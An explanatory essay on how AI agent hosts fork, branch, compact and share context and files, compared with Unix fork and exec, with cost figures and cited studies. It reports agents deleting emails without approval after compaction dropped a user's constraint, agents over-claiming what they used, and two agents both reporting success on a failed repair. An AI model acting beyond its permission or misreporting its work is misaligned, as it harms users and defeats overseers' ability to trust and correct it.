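Each child copied from a long conversation sends the whole history to the model again, but prefix caching, also known as prompt caching, avoids much of the repeated computation. A language model's intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 100,000 tokens, the provider can therefore store the results from the first request and reuse them for the second. Providers usually charge less for tokens they take from the cache.

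A provider can reuse its results from an earlier request only up to the first token that differs. If two 100,000-token requests differ only at token 5,000, the provider can reuse its results for the first 4,999 tokens but has to process the other 95,001 again. Copy-on-write in Unix repeats less work, because changing one byte makes the kernel copy only the page containing it.

The system prompt and tool descriptions normally come before the conversation, so a child with the same history but different tools may be unable to reuse any of its parent's prompt cache. This helps explain why a forked subagent gets the same system prompt, tools and history as its parent. Anthropic attributes the cache reuse in Claude Code to the identical system prompt and tool definitions. Qwen Code also gives all forks the same placeholder results, so that their requests are identical up to the task.

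Claude Code limits how many layers deep subagents can start other subagents. At the limit, a fresh subagent loses the tool for starting them, whereas a fork keeps the tool but gets an error when it calls it. A fork's list of tools is therefore not a reliable guide to what it can do. Caching probably also explains this difference, because removing the tool would change the beginning of the fork's request.

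Suppose a parent with a 100,000-token history starts three forks. Without a cache, the provider must process 300,000 tokens of shared history for their first calls. If cached tokens cost, for illustration, a tenth of the normal input price, that history costs as much as 30,000 tokens at full price. If the parent's cache entry has expired, the history costs the full price of 100,000 tokens for the first fork and the equivalent of 10,000 for each of the other two, or 120,000 in total.

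Forks aren't always cheaper than fresh subagents, because a child pays for its history on every call. Let *H* be the length of the copied history, *n* the number of calls each child makes and *r* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Over its whole run, a fork pays *nrH* for the history. A fresh subagent that has to read *G* tokens of files to get started pays the full price for them once and the cached price on its other calls, which comes to *G*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *H* = 100,000, *n* = 20 and *r* = 0.1, the costs in full-price tokens are:

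| What each child needs to know | Three forks | Three fresh subagents |
|---|---|---|
| all 100,000 tokens | 600,000 | 870,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 600,000 | 87,000 |

The break-even point is about 69,000 tokens. If each child needs to read less than that, it is cheaper to let it read what it needs. The calculation leaves out any extra charge for storing tokens in the cache. It also leaves out the tokens that a fresh subagent generates while it looks for the right files, and counting these would favour the fork. The result agrees with Anthropic's claim that a fork costs less for tasks that need the same context, but the saving depends on how much of that context the task needs, and forking a long conversation for a small task is expensive.

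Caching affects only price and speed. A cached token takes up as much space as any other token in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. With a window of 200,000 tokens, each fork in the example would start with the window half full.

### Full, partial and no inheritance

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, divide subagents into three classes according to what they inherit from the parent's memory. In this scheme "memory" includes saved notes and retrieved documents as well as the conversation. A child with full inheritance gets all of the parent's memory, a child with partial inheritance gets a subset that the parent selects, and an "agent-agnostic" child gets none. If *m(a)* is the parent's memory, *m(b)* the child's, and *σ(a, b)* the selected subset, the scheme limits what each child may have access to:

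- full: *m(b)* ⊆ *m(a)*
- partial: *m(b)* ⊆ *σ(a, b)*
- none: *m(b)* = ∅

For conversation history, a forked subagent belongs in the full class. Forking at a cursor copies part of the history, but that part must start at the beginning. If the agent read the password at item 30 and did the useful work afterwards, the user can't copy that work without also copying the password.

Fresh subagents are harder to classify. The host copies none of the conversation, which suggests the last class, but the parent writes the prompt and can include anything from its own context. If A had pasted the database password into C's instructions, C would have seen it without inheriting any history. The class describes what the software copies automatically, so an investigator still has to read the prompt.

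Cai and colleagues find that inheritance can turn one compromised agent into several, because a child that inherits its parent's memory also inherits any malicious or outdated instructions in it. The child's copy doesn't change when the parent's memory does, so if the user tells the parent after a fork that an earlier instruction was wrong, the child keeps the instruction without the correction. As with inherited secrets in Unix, the child can receive such an instruction without anyone deciding to pass it on.

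### "Fork" as a name for a fresh start

*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training agents whose work spans several contexts. Like Quine, its web-research agent has a tool named "fork" that starts agents without the parent's conversation. Each call starts one to three subagents, each with standard instructions and one task. The subagents can search the web and open pages, but they can't start other subagents. The main agent waits for all of them to finish, then receives a single message with their answers and any failures. A Unix programmer would do this by forking up to three times, calling exec in each child and waiting for all the children.

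In Xu and colleagues' experiments, delegating to subagents that started from a fresh prompt brought little benefit. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions, a small untrained model answered 23.2% correctly when it worked alone and 21.6% when it could use subagents. With training, a single agent reached 32.0%, and an agent trained to use subagents reached 32.5%. These small differences come from one model on one benchmark. The experiment also had no subagents that started with a copy of the main agent's conversation, so it can't show whether a lack of background limited the fresh ones.

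Claude Code uses "fork" both for starting an agent from a copied conversation and for starting one from a fresh prompt. According to Anthropic, a skill (a reusable set of instructions) with the setting `context: fork` runs in a subagent that starts without the conversation history. However, if the Agent tool starts a subagent of type "fork", that subagent gets the full history. The command `/fork` normally copies the conversation into a new independent session, but if the user has turned off the agent view feature, it starts a forked subagent that reports back.

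If a log stores only the word "fork", the word could therefore mean any of the three columns in the table above. To find every agent that saw the password, an investigator would need to check every Codex fork made after the original agent read it. In Mosaic's design, the investigator could start with the task prompts, which are much shorter.

The one sentence in Quine's paper that describes children as inheriting "context history" also conflicts with the rest of the design. Ke describes a runtime that creates fresh instances of its own program, each with a new mission as its command-line argument. The conversation is in process memory, which starts empty in each new instance. Ke also recommends forking for splitting up a problem too large for one context window, which would make little sense if every child began with the parent's history already in its window.

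One way to reconcile the sentence with the rest is to read "context history" as a compressed summary of earlier work. Quine's children inherit copies of the parent's environment variables, and Ke suggests using these to carry such summaries. On that reading, a Quine child doesn't receive the conversation itself, but it can receive the parent's summary of it separately from its task prompt.

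## Branching files and processes, and keeping one branch's work

A conversation fork normally leaves both sessions editing the same files. Suppose a user wants to know how many database connections the web shop should keep open. The user forks a session twice, asks one fork to try 50 connections and the other to try 5, and runs both in the project's directory:

1. The first fork writes `pool_size: 50` in `config.yaml`.
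2. The second fork changes the same line to `pool_size: 5`.
3. The first fork runs the load test, which reads the file and opens 5 connections.

The first fork then reports that 50 connections perform badly. Its history contains only its own edit, so neither the model nor a person reading the transcript can tell that the test used a different value. To run both experiments at once, each fork needs its own copy of the files.

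### Git worktrees

The usual way to get one is with a worktree, a feature of the version-control system Git. A worktree is an additional working directory attached to the same repository, with its own files and its own branch (a separate line of saved changes). Claude Code can start a session in a worktree, and according to Anthropic, Claude can also request one for a forked subagent. Afterwards, the user merges the branch with Git's ordinary commands or deletes it. If two branches changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict that someone has to resolve.

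The files and the conversation may start from different points. By default, Anthropic starts a new worktree from the main branch on the remote server, not from the user's current work. A forked subagent can therefore inherit a conversation in which the agent has just rewritten `search.py`, but get a copy of the file without the rewrite. A setting makes worktrees start from the latest local commit instead, but they still lack uncommitted edits. They also lack files that Git doesn't track, such as a `.env` file with passwords, unless the project lists them for copying. A record of such a fork needs the starting points of both the conversation and the files.

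The isolation also has gaps. Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing the original directory, but it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so `cp` can still overwrite a file there. If the user approves a shell command in a worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval normally also applies in the original directory and every other worktree, even after the user removes the worktree where they gave it.

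*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) presents a sandbox that can fork while its tools are running. It adds two objections to using Git worktrees: they duplicate files that the agent will never change, and Git works better with text than with large binary files such as design files or model weights.

### Branch contexts

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose that the operating system should do this job. Their *branch context* combines a private view of a directory with a group of processes that work in it. An agent with three candidate fixes for a bug would use it as follows:

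1. The host creates three branches from the project directory, called the origin, which becomes read-only while they exist.
2. Each branch gets an empty layer for its changes. All three at first see the origin's files, and a branch's first write to a file puts a copy in its own layer (copy-on-write, applied to files).
3. In each branch, the agent applies one fix, installs what it needs and runs the tests. No branch can see another's changes.
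4. The second branch passes its tests and commits, which applies its changes to the origin.
5. The commit invalidates the other two branches. They started from files that have since changed, so committing them could damage the fix.

A branch that fails can abort, which discards its layer and leaves the origin and the other branches unchanged. A branch can also create sub-branches. The winning sub-branch commits to its parent branch, and the parent must commit before the change reaches the origin.

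Only the first branch to commit keeps its work, but it needn't be the first to finish. Wang and Zheng's Python library, BranchContext, can commit the first candidate that succeeds, or wait for every candidate and commit the one with the highest score.

Freezing the origin prevents merge conflicts, but the user can't edit the project until the branches finish. For agents that operate a desktop, *TClone* (2026) lets the user keep working in their own branch and supports a controlled merge with the agent's branch.

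### How BranchFS finds and deletes files

BranchFS implements the file part of this design. It uses FUSE, a Linux mechanism that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem, so it needs no administrator rights and works on top of any existing filesystem.

To find a file, BranchFS looks in the current branch's layer, then in each ancestor's, then in the base directory, and uses the first match. It records a deletion as a *tombstone*, and a search that reaches one reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the tombstone, the search would continue to an older copy and the file would reappear.

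Suppose branch `fix` changes `search.py` and deletes `helpers.py`, and then creates a nested branch, `fix-cache`, which changes only `cache.py`:

| File | Layer of `fix-cache` | Layer of `fix` | Base directory | What `fix-cache` sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cache.py` | changed copy | – | original | its own copy |
| `search.py` | – | changed copy | original | the copy from `fix` |
| `helpers.py` | – | tombstone | original | no file |
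| `config.yaml` | – | – | original | the original |

On commit, BranchFS applies the branch's deletions to the parent, copies the changed files, and then increments a counter, which invalidates the sibling branches. Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all, but they tested only its speed, not what remains if the machine crashes halfway through the copying.

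Because the layers hold whole files, changing one byte of a 1 MB file copies the full megabyte. If a symbolic link in the project gives the full path of a file elsewhere, a program that follows it leaves the branch and reaches the original file.

The software seems to have moved away from the paper's rule that a commit invalidates its siblings. A copy of the project's README from March 2026, in Ecosyste.ms' *BranchFS*, has an example where one agent commits and the other agent's branch still works. In a later version, Multikernel's *BranchFS*, each branch reads from a snapshot of its parent taken at creation, so a sibling's commit can't change the files it reads. But a commit still copies the branch's files over the parent's, and the README mentions no check for conflicts. If both branches had changed `config.yaml`, the second commit would presumably overwrite the first.

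### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng tested BranchFS on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. Each figure is the median of ten trials.

| Operation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a branch from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 files | 292 µs | 317 µs | 310 µs |
| Commit 1 KB, 100 KB or 1 MB of changes | 317 µs | 514 µs | 2,100 µs |
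| Abort with 1 KB, 100 KB or 1 MB of changes | 315 µs | 365 µs | 890 µs |

In BranchFS, creating a branch and committing a megabyte takes about 2.4 milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Creation time hardly depends on the size of the project, because BranchFS only makes a new directory for the layer. The BranchFS timings predate the snapshot design, which may take longer for large projects.

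BranchFS slows down reading. On a 50 MB file, the ordinary filesystem read 8,800 MB per second and BranchFS read 1,655. A mode in which the kernel reads unmodified files directly raised BranchFS's speed to 7,236, but it requires an administrator privilege that the design otherwise avoids. BranchFS wrote slightly faster than the ordinary filesystem, but only because it doesn't force data onto the disk until a commit. These tests show that branching is fast, but none involved an agent, so they don't show whether it helps agents solve more tasks.

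### The proposed `branch()` call

BranchFS separates files, but a losing branch may also leave a compiler or a test server running. Linux can stop a set of processes together if they are in the same cgroup, a kernel-managed group of processes. In slides for Open Source Summit 2026, also titled *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng describe how this can fail. If a process starts a child before the host adds the process to a cgroup, the child stays outside the group and survives when the host kills the branch. Linux can now create a process directly inside a cgroup, which prevents this, but a branch also needs its own view of the files and protection from its siblings. Wang and Zheng want a single system call that sets up all of this or none of it.

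Their `branch()` call has three operations: create, commit and abort. The creator chooses among four flags:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| BR_FS (required) | each child gets its own branch of the files |
| BR_MEMORY | each child also gets a copy-on-write branch of the parent's memory |
| BR_ISOLATE | siblings can't send signals to each other or inspect each other with a debugger |
| BR_CLOSE_FDS | each child starts without the parent's open descriptors and reopens files in its own branch |

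One call can create several children. It returns 0 in the parent and 1, 2, 3 and so on in the children, whereas fork returns 0 in the child. When a child commits, the kernel terminates its siblings. A sibling that tries to commit after that child gets the error ESTALE, which means its branch is out of date.

Wang and Zheng share Baumann and colleagues' objection to fork and present the flags as an alternative to implicit inheritance. But unless the caller sets BR_CLOSE_FDS, children still inherit open file descriptors, which give them access to files outside their branches.

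After committing, the winning child can take over its parent's PID, so that other programs see one continuous process. Wang and Zheng compare this to exec, except that a child already running, rather than a new program, continues under the parent's PID. For example, if process 200 creates children 301, 302 and 303, and 302 wins, 302 continues as process 200. They call the takeover optional in one passage and treat it as the normal outcome in another.

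When Wang and Zheng wrote the paper, `branch()` was only a design. In their Open Source Summit slides, they report a working prototype consisting of three patches to Linux 6.17. It can create, commit and abort branches, and terminate the losing ones. It accepts the BR_ISOLATE flag, but the flag has no effect yet, so siblings can still kill each other. The kernel part also lacks memory branching and nested branches. In a virtual machine, creating a branch took 61 to 70 microseconds and committing one took 12 to 25, though Wang and Zheng describe these measurements as sanity checks, not final benchmarks. The call isn't part of standard Linux, and they plan to submit it to the kernel developers for comment.

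### Commit and merge as lineage relations

A fork relation records where a branch began but not what happened to its work. In the example with three fixes, every branch has the same fork relation to the origin, but only the second branch's changes are in the shop's code. To find out which agent wrote a faulty line, an investigator needs the commit relation, which runs from the branch back to its parent.

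A subagent's final message also goes back to its parent, but it enters the parent's context, whereas a commit changes files. Either can happen without the other. If the second branch commits without sending a report, the main agent works with code that its context doesn't explain. If the first branch reports its fix and then loses the race, the main agent's context describes a fix that isn't in the files.

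Someone also has to decide whether to commit. In Wang and Zheng's sample program, the branch's own process commits if its attempt succeeds. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines agent code and can use BranchFS. After the confined program exits, the tool can commit, discard or keep the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a filesystem in which only the user can commit or abort, after reviewing the changes. Under that rule, the web shop's old logs that agent A deleted would have stayed in place until the user committed the deletion. A commit record that names only the branch doesn't show whether a person approved the result or the agent accepted its own work.

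Keeping only one branch can discard useful work. If one branch repairs the search page and another repairs the checkout, the user probably wants both. Wang and Zheng leave merging to future work and suggest starting with branches that changed different files. Merging these can still break the code, because one branch may rename a function while another adds a new file that calls it by its old name.

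Wen, Wang and Xu (2026), in *OpenRath*, present a library that does merge branches. An OpenRath session contains the conversation together with records of tool use, token use and the sandbox where commands run, and programs pass it from one agent to the next. It has three operations for branching:

- **Fork** copies a session and keeps the link to its parent.
- **Detach** copies the content but makes the new session the root of a separate lineage.
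- **Merge** joins two sessions and records both as parents.

After a merge, the lineage is no longer a tree. A record with room for only one parent would omit the other, which might be the session in which an agent read the database password. Detach creates a similar problem by design, because the copied content can include the password, but an investigator who follows parent links from the original session wouldn't reach the copy. OpenRath's exported records include the operation's name as well as the parents' identifiers, so a search can at least find detached sessions for closer inspection.

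OpenRath merges two sessions only if they share a running sandbox, or if neither has started one and both are set to use the same type. Sessions that share a running sandbox normally work on the same files, so OpenRath can join their conversations without reconciling two versions of a project. Under the paper's rule, BranchFS gives each branch separate files but keeps only one branch's version, so it doesn't have to reconcile them either. Neither design deals with two branches whose conversations and files have both diverged.

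Wen and colleagues' tests check whether OpenRath exports the lineage correctly, not whether the merged work is good. In the database experiment, a merged history could contain one report recommending 50 connections and another recommending 5, and the model would have to choose between them.

### What an abort can't undo

A branch also has to include everything its work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses Python to try different table layouts in a database. If the host branches only the database, the Python process keeps outdated information about the tables. If it branches only the process, each trial changes the database for all the others. The paper proposes branching the whole operating-system environment where necessary and using a database's own branching where available.

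Even that doesn't cover other machines. Suppose each of the three candidate fixes sends a customer a test order confirmation. The host keeps one branch and discards two, but the customer has received three emails. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that an abort doesn't reverse network activity and suggest holding outgoing messages until the branch commits. This would work for the emails, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

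*DeltaBox* (2026), a sandbox that can return a branch to an earlier state, repeats requests that are harmless to repeat, such as package downloads. Changes to a remote database need help from outside the sandbox. The remote service can keep them provisional, the host can delay them, or a later action can compensate for them. Compensation doesn't erase the original action. After a refund, for example, the accounts still show both the payment and the refund.

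Open network connections are also difficult to copy. After a Unix fork, the parent and child share any connections that were already open, and their messages can mix. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes an agent-training system that closes external connections at each fork and lets each copy open its own. Otherwise, a server could receive commands from several branches as if they came from one client, and might carry out the same command twice.

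A host therefore has to keep an aborted branch's conversation and tool-call log even though it discards the branch's files. If a losing branch copied the database password into a public bug report, the report stays online after the abort. BranchFS deletes that branch's layer, so the host can trace the leak only through those records.

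## Replacing the context of a running agent

In a context replacement, the host rebuilds the context of a running session without changing its identifier. The agent can lose most of its conversation and keep working. The closest Unix operation is exec, which gives a process a new program and new memory but keeps its PID. Agent hosts have more freedom than exec allows, because they can replace the conversation, the model and the instructions separately.

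### An agent that calls exec

Quine, Ke's system of agents that run as Unix processes, uses the real system call. An agent receives its task, called the mission, as an argument and reads its material from standard input. When its context window fills up, the agent can renew itself:

1. It saves its progress in environment variables, or in files if there is a lot to save.
2. The host program calls exec with its own program file and the same mission. This clears the conversation but keeps the PID.
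3. The program starts again with an empty conversation and builds a new context from the mission and the saved notes.
4. Standard input is still open at the position where the agent stopped, so it goes on reading from there.

Ke tried this on retrieval tasks, such as finding the sixth short essay about distance in a long conversation. The inputs ranged from 4,000 to 279,000 tokens, and the agent didn't need to renew itself for inputs of up to 7,000 tokens. In one run with 178,000 tokens, it renewed itself nine times and read from the input about 50 times. With 279,000 tokens, it needed about 12 renewals and 80 reads. One set of notes recorded that the agent had found four essays and reached roughly token 100,000.

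For comparison, Ke also loaded each whole input into a single context. Quine succeeded on all eight samples, while this baseline failed on five, according to the main text. The paper's breakdown adds up to six failures, on three of the five short samples and all three long ones. Ke calls the runs exploratory and makes no statistical claims. Quine never renewed its context on the short samples, so only the three long ones can be evidence for exec. Some other difference must explain the baseline's failures on the short samples, perhaps the way Quine separates the task from the material.

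A renewed agent depends heavily on its notes. If it had miscounted the essays before a renewal and its input came through a pipe, it couldn't recount them. After exec, a process is still the parent of every process it started, but the new copy of the program has no record of them unless the notes mention them. In another of Ke's runs, an agent saved the PIDs of its five children before it renewed itself.

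Quine's exec can also load a different program, which needn't be an agent. A process could be an agent before the call and an ordinary `sort` command afterwards, with the same PID.

### How current products compact a conversation

Most hosts shorten a long conversation by compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the method that Codex and most other popular agents use. When the number of tokens passes a threshold, the host sends the model the whole history with a fixed request for a summary. The summary replaces the history in later calls. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens.

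Codex keeps the thread ID after compaction and adds an item to the thread to mark the change. Its compaction prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, instructs the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM". The host then precedes the summary with an introduction that begins "Another language model started to solve this problem". The model reads this even if it wrote the summary itself, so the context describes two agents although the thread ID suggests that one has been working all along.

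Claude Code builds the new context from several sources besides the summary. Anthropic explains that the host reloads the project's main instruction file and re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path. Instructions that apply only to certain directories don't return automatically, because they entered the conversation when the agent opened a matching file, and compaction summarises them along with everything else. According to Anthropic, developers can also have a script add text after every compaction by attaching it to the session-start event and restricting it to starts that follow a compaction.

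Re-reading files complicates the search for the leaked database password in the web-shop example. Even if the summary leaves the password out, the host could add it back by re-reading the configuration file. If someone had changed the password in the meantime, the new context would contain a password that the old context never had.

### Whether the old turns remain on disk

In Claude Code, compaction removes old turns from the model's context but leaves them in the session's log. *How Claude Code Session Continuation Works* (Claude, 2026), a blog post that the model wrote after helping a developer build a program to read these logs, describes them in the most detail. At each compaction, the host writes a boundary record with the session's ID, the number of tokens before compaction, and whether the host or the user started the compaction. The boundary's ordinary parent field is empty, so a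 program that follows parent links stops there, but a separate field identifies the last message before the compaction. The summary comes after the boundary, and the original messages remain before it. One session in the developer's files ran for 21 hours and had five boundaries.

This isn't a dependable archive. Anthropic warns that the format is internal and changes between versions, and Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period. When a user resumes a compacted session, the host loads the last summary in place of the messages it covers, along with the remaining messages. Developers who want a copy can run a backup script just before each compaction, as Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* shows.

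A model provider can also compact the conversation on its own servers, which makes the host's request log an unreliable record of what the model saw. AWS's *Compaction* describes how this works for Claude. The provider returns a block containing the summary, which the host appends to the conversation. On later requests, the provider drops everything before that block. The host may therefore still be sending the message with the password long after the model has stopped receiving it, and a text search of the requests would report an exposure that didn't happen.

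OpenAI's version causes the opposite error. *Compaction* describes a service that takes a full context and returns a shorter one containing an encrypted item, which carries information from earlier turns in a form people can't read. In OpenAI's example, the user's message remains as plain text beside it. If the encrypted item contained the password, a search of the later requests would not find it.

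### What summaries lose

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often compaction preserves "side constraints", which are instructions that limit how an agent may do a task, such as "don't act until I tell you to". In the first experiment, an agent given that instruction reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the host compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

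The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Losing the constraint made this much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the constraint (37%), compared with two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message, so there were probably only 20 different summaries. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the constraint, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

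In larger tests, Wang and colleagues inserted a constraint into the first user message of histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods preserved 17% of these constraints. The researchers also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, and no method preserved more than 28.6%. Retention was much higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% on one dataset at 10,000 tokens.

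Current products may do better than these averages. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or open-weight, and the researchers made many of the histories by joining separate conversations. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model they tested, preserved from 6.7% to 98% of the constraints, depending on the test.

Repeated compaction adds to the loss. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the latest summary is the agent's only record of the turns it has lost, and is also the input for the next summary. If each compaction independently had a 90% chance of preserving a constraint, the constraint's chance of surviving five compactions would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

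Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraints into a list, which the host adds to the context after compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints in the three tests with inserted constraints. Quine's environment variables serve a similar purpose, because they also survive the loss of the conversation. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has an option that warns the model to save notes before compaction, but the model still has to decide what to save. The option is off by default.

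### Changing the model, the instructions or the role

Compaction leaves an agent's model in place, but a client can replace the model too. According to OpenAI, when a Codex client names a different model for a turn, the thread keeps its ID and history, and the new model becomes the default for later turns. The client can change the developer instructions in the same way. If it resumes a thread with a different model, Codex gives the new model a one-time instruction about the switch.

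Unix has no counterpart to changing an agent's model while keeping its conversation. Exec replaces the program and its memory together, because the contents of memory normally make sense only to the program that created them. Any language model can process the text of a conversation, so the host can change the model and keep the text. The new model then receives the old one's messages, including any mistakes, as earlier replies in the same conversation, so a record has to name the model for each turn.

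In a *handoff*, a different agent role takes over the work, with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. Unlike a subagent, the new role can continue in the same conversation. Codex's code reviewer runs in the existing thread by default, and Codex adds one item when the reviewer starts and another when it finishes. If the client asks for a "detached" review, Codex forks a new thread with its own ID. The reviewer has the same job in both cases, so the thread ID alone doesn't show whether the role has changed.

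A role can also change when a user resumes a session. Claude Code normally keeps the session's previous agent role, including its limits on tools, but the user can choose another. If Claude Code can't find the original role's definition, it shows a warning and continues with the default tools. A session that was limited to reading files might therefore be able to edit them after it resumes.

Claude Code's `/clear` command restarts the work more completely. The host program keeps running, but it saves the old session and starts a new one with an empty context. If the agent has written its plan to a file, the user can ask it to read the file and carry on. The work then continues under a new session ID, and only the file connects it to the earlier conversation.

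| Operation | Conversation | Model and instructions | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine's exec | fresh, but saved notes remain | kept by default | PID kept |
| Compaction in Claude Code or Codex | summary replaces older turns | kept | session or thread ID kept |
| `/clear` in Claude Code | fresh, but notes in files remain | standing instructions loaded again | new session ID |
| New model in Codex | kept | new model | thread ID kept |
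| Codex review, default | continues in the same thread | reviewer role | thread ID kept |
| Codex review, detached | forked | reviewer role | new thread ID |

### Where the comparison with exec fails

Exec discards a process's memory by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows that a process called exec also knows what kind of state it lost. With compaction, a model chooses what to keep, and *Parallel Context Compaction* notes that a second run might keep different information. *KVMem* (2026) adds that two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, an investigator who had only the summary "the shop reads its database settings from a configuration file" couldn't tell whether the agent had seen the password.

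A host could also compact by a fixed rule, such as keeping the last five turns. A record would then need only the position of the cut. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, this method lost almost every constraint that came at the start of a history. It did somewhat better on the GitHub issues, where it preserved 17.5% of constraints because the agents had sometimes repeated them while they worked. A model-written summary can preserve more, but its record has to contain more than the position of a cut.

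Suppose the web shop's user approved the deletion of one directory of old logs, and the summary shortens this to "the user approved deleting old logs". An hour later, the agent deletes a second directory. The session ID hasn't changed, and the agent's context contains a sentence that seems to permit the deletion. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect an error like this from the compacted context alone. They would have to compare it with the original message.

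An investigator could also attribute that sentence to the wrong author. In the log format Claude describes, the summary has the type and role of a user message, and a separate flag marks it as machine-generated. A program that ignored the flag would report that the user had approved deleting old logs in general.

A record of a context replacement therefore needs at least four things:

- The old context, or a reference to its last message in a log that the host will keep. The boundary record in Claude Code has such a reference.
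- The new context as the model received it, including re-read files and any text that a script added.
- The summary, in a form that people can read.
- The summary's author, which means both the model and the prompt it followed. Wang and colleagues had the same model write summaries with two different prompts. On two of their three datasets, one prompt preserved more constraints than the other, by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

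The summary's author isn't always the model that does the rest of the work. Arize's *Compact Agent Session* documents a service that lets the caller choose which model writes the summary. OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists an optional field that identifies who created a compaction item.

The compaction record that benbrandt proposed for the Agent Client Protocol covers only part of this list. It gives each compaction its own ID and a fixed position in the session's timeline. The record can include the part of the summary that is suitable for the user to see, but the agent may omit it. The record doesn't have to include the complete new context, and it has no dedicated field for the summary's author. With this record alone, an investigator could establish that the second deletion came after a compaction, but might not find out which sentence the agent relied on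 or which model wrote it.

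## Agents that share state while they run

A copied history, a task prompt and a summary each determine what an agent's context contains at one moment. Two live agents can continue to affect each other after that if they share state, meaning memory, files or messages that both can read and at least one can change. There are four levels of sharing:

| What the agents share | How one agent's change reaches the other | Nearest Unix counterpart |
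|---|---|---|
| a file workspace | the other agent reads the file | separate processes using the same files |
| a memory store or notes file | the other agent looks up the entry, or the host adds it to the context | separate processes using the same database |
| messages | the host adds the message to the recipient's context | processes connected by a pipe |
| a model cache | the other agent's next token can already depend on it | threads created with CLONE_VM, which run in the same memory |

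Claude Code's subagents normally share the main agent's files but not its working directory. According to Anthropic, a subagent's `cd` lasts for one command and does not affect the main conversation.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that gives agents a memory store and messaging. Entries in the store normally belong to one session, but an agent can ask for a global entry, which later sessions can also use. The host keeps earlier versions of each entry, so a bad edit can be undone. An agent can send messages to its parent, children and siblings, and a message waits in a queue if the recipient isn't active. Claude Code also has a message tool for subagents, which separate sessions can use to write to each other.

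### Two agents and one task list

Suppose agent A in the web shop has started a second subagent, E, alongside C. The shop's task list is a file with ten open items, and each subagent has just finished one.

1. C reads the list. All ten items are open.
2. E reads the same list.
3. C closes item 3 and writes the whole list back, with nine items open.
4. E closes item 7 in the copy it read in step 2 and writes that back.

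The file now has nine open items instead of eight, because E's copy still listed item 3 as open. Programmers call this a lost update. Neither agent received an error, and C's transcript correctly records that it closed item 3. If item 3 was "email customers about the refund", the next agent to read the list may send that email again.

With a lock, C reserves the file before step 1 and releases it after step 3. E has to wait, then reads a list with nine open items and writes one with eight.

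With version numbers, neither agent waits. Both agents read version 1, and each write must name the version it is based on. C's write succeeds and creates version 2. The store rejects E's write because version 1 is no longer current, so E reads version 2, closes item 7 in that version, and writes version 3, which has eight items open.

In an append-only file, the agents add lines such as "item 3 closed" and never rewrite the list. The file keeps both lines, and applying them in either order leaves eight open items. This works because the two changes are independent. If C adds "item 3 closed" and E adds "item 3 still needs a test", the file keeps both lines, but a reader needs a rule to decide which one counts.

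*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested four agents writing to one shared item without these protections, and they silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment with 40 contributions per trial, version checks preserved all of them, while a store that simply accepted the latest write kept ten.

Version checks keep every contribution, including those that contradict each other, so they don't make the result coherent. When several agents wrote one text together, a judge model found contradictions in every text produced with version checks and in 85.6% of those produced without them.

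An agent's work can also be out of date even if it overwrites nothing. Suppose E reads that the shop uses PostgreSQL and starts writing a database script for it. If C switches the shop to a different database before E finishes, E's script will be for the wrong database. S-Bus therefore logs the version of every item it sends to an agent, and rejects the agent's next write if any of those items has changed.

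If the log covers only one step, it misses most of the items that agents used in that step. Only 26.1% appeared as requests, presumably because the agents had read many of the others earlier. Keeping the log for a whole session raised this to 99.8%. But Khan calculated that figure from the agents' own reports of what they had used, and a human annotator judged 49% of those reports to be over-claims.

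### When each agent takes minutes

Locks and version checks come from databases, where an operation typically takes milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why they suit agents less well. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model generates text, and other agents have to wait. With version checks, the host may reject an agent's work at the end and make it start again, which wastes those minutes. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as a whole repository, so they conflict with each other more often.

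In one of the paper's examples, two agents worked on a live cluster, a group of machines that run services together. One had to repair every service running a faulty version of its program, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent read the program version before the repair. The copy therefore ran the faulty version, the repair missed it, and both agents reported success.

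If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams give each agent its own files to edit. That wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the two agents never wrote to the same object.

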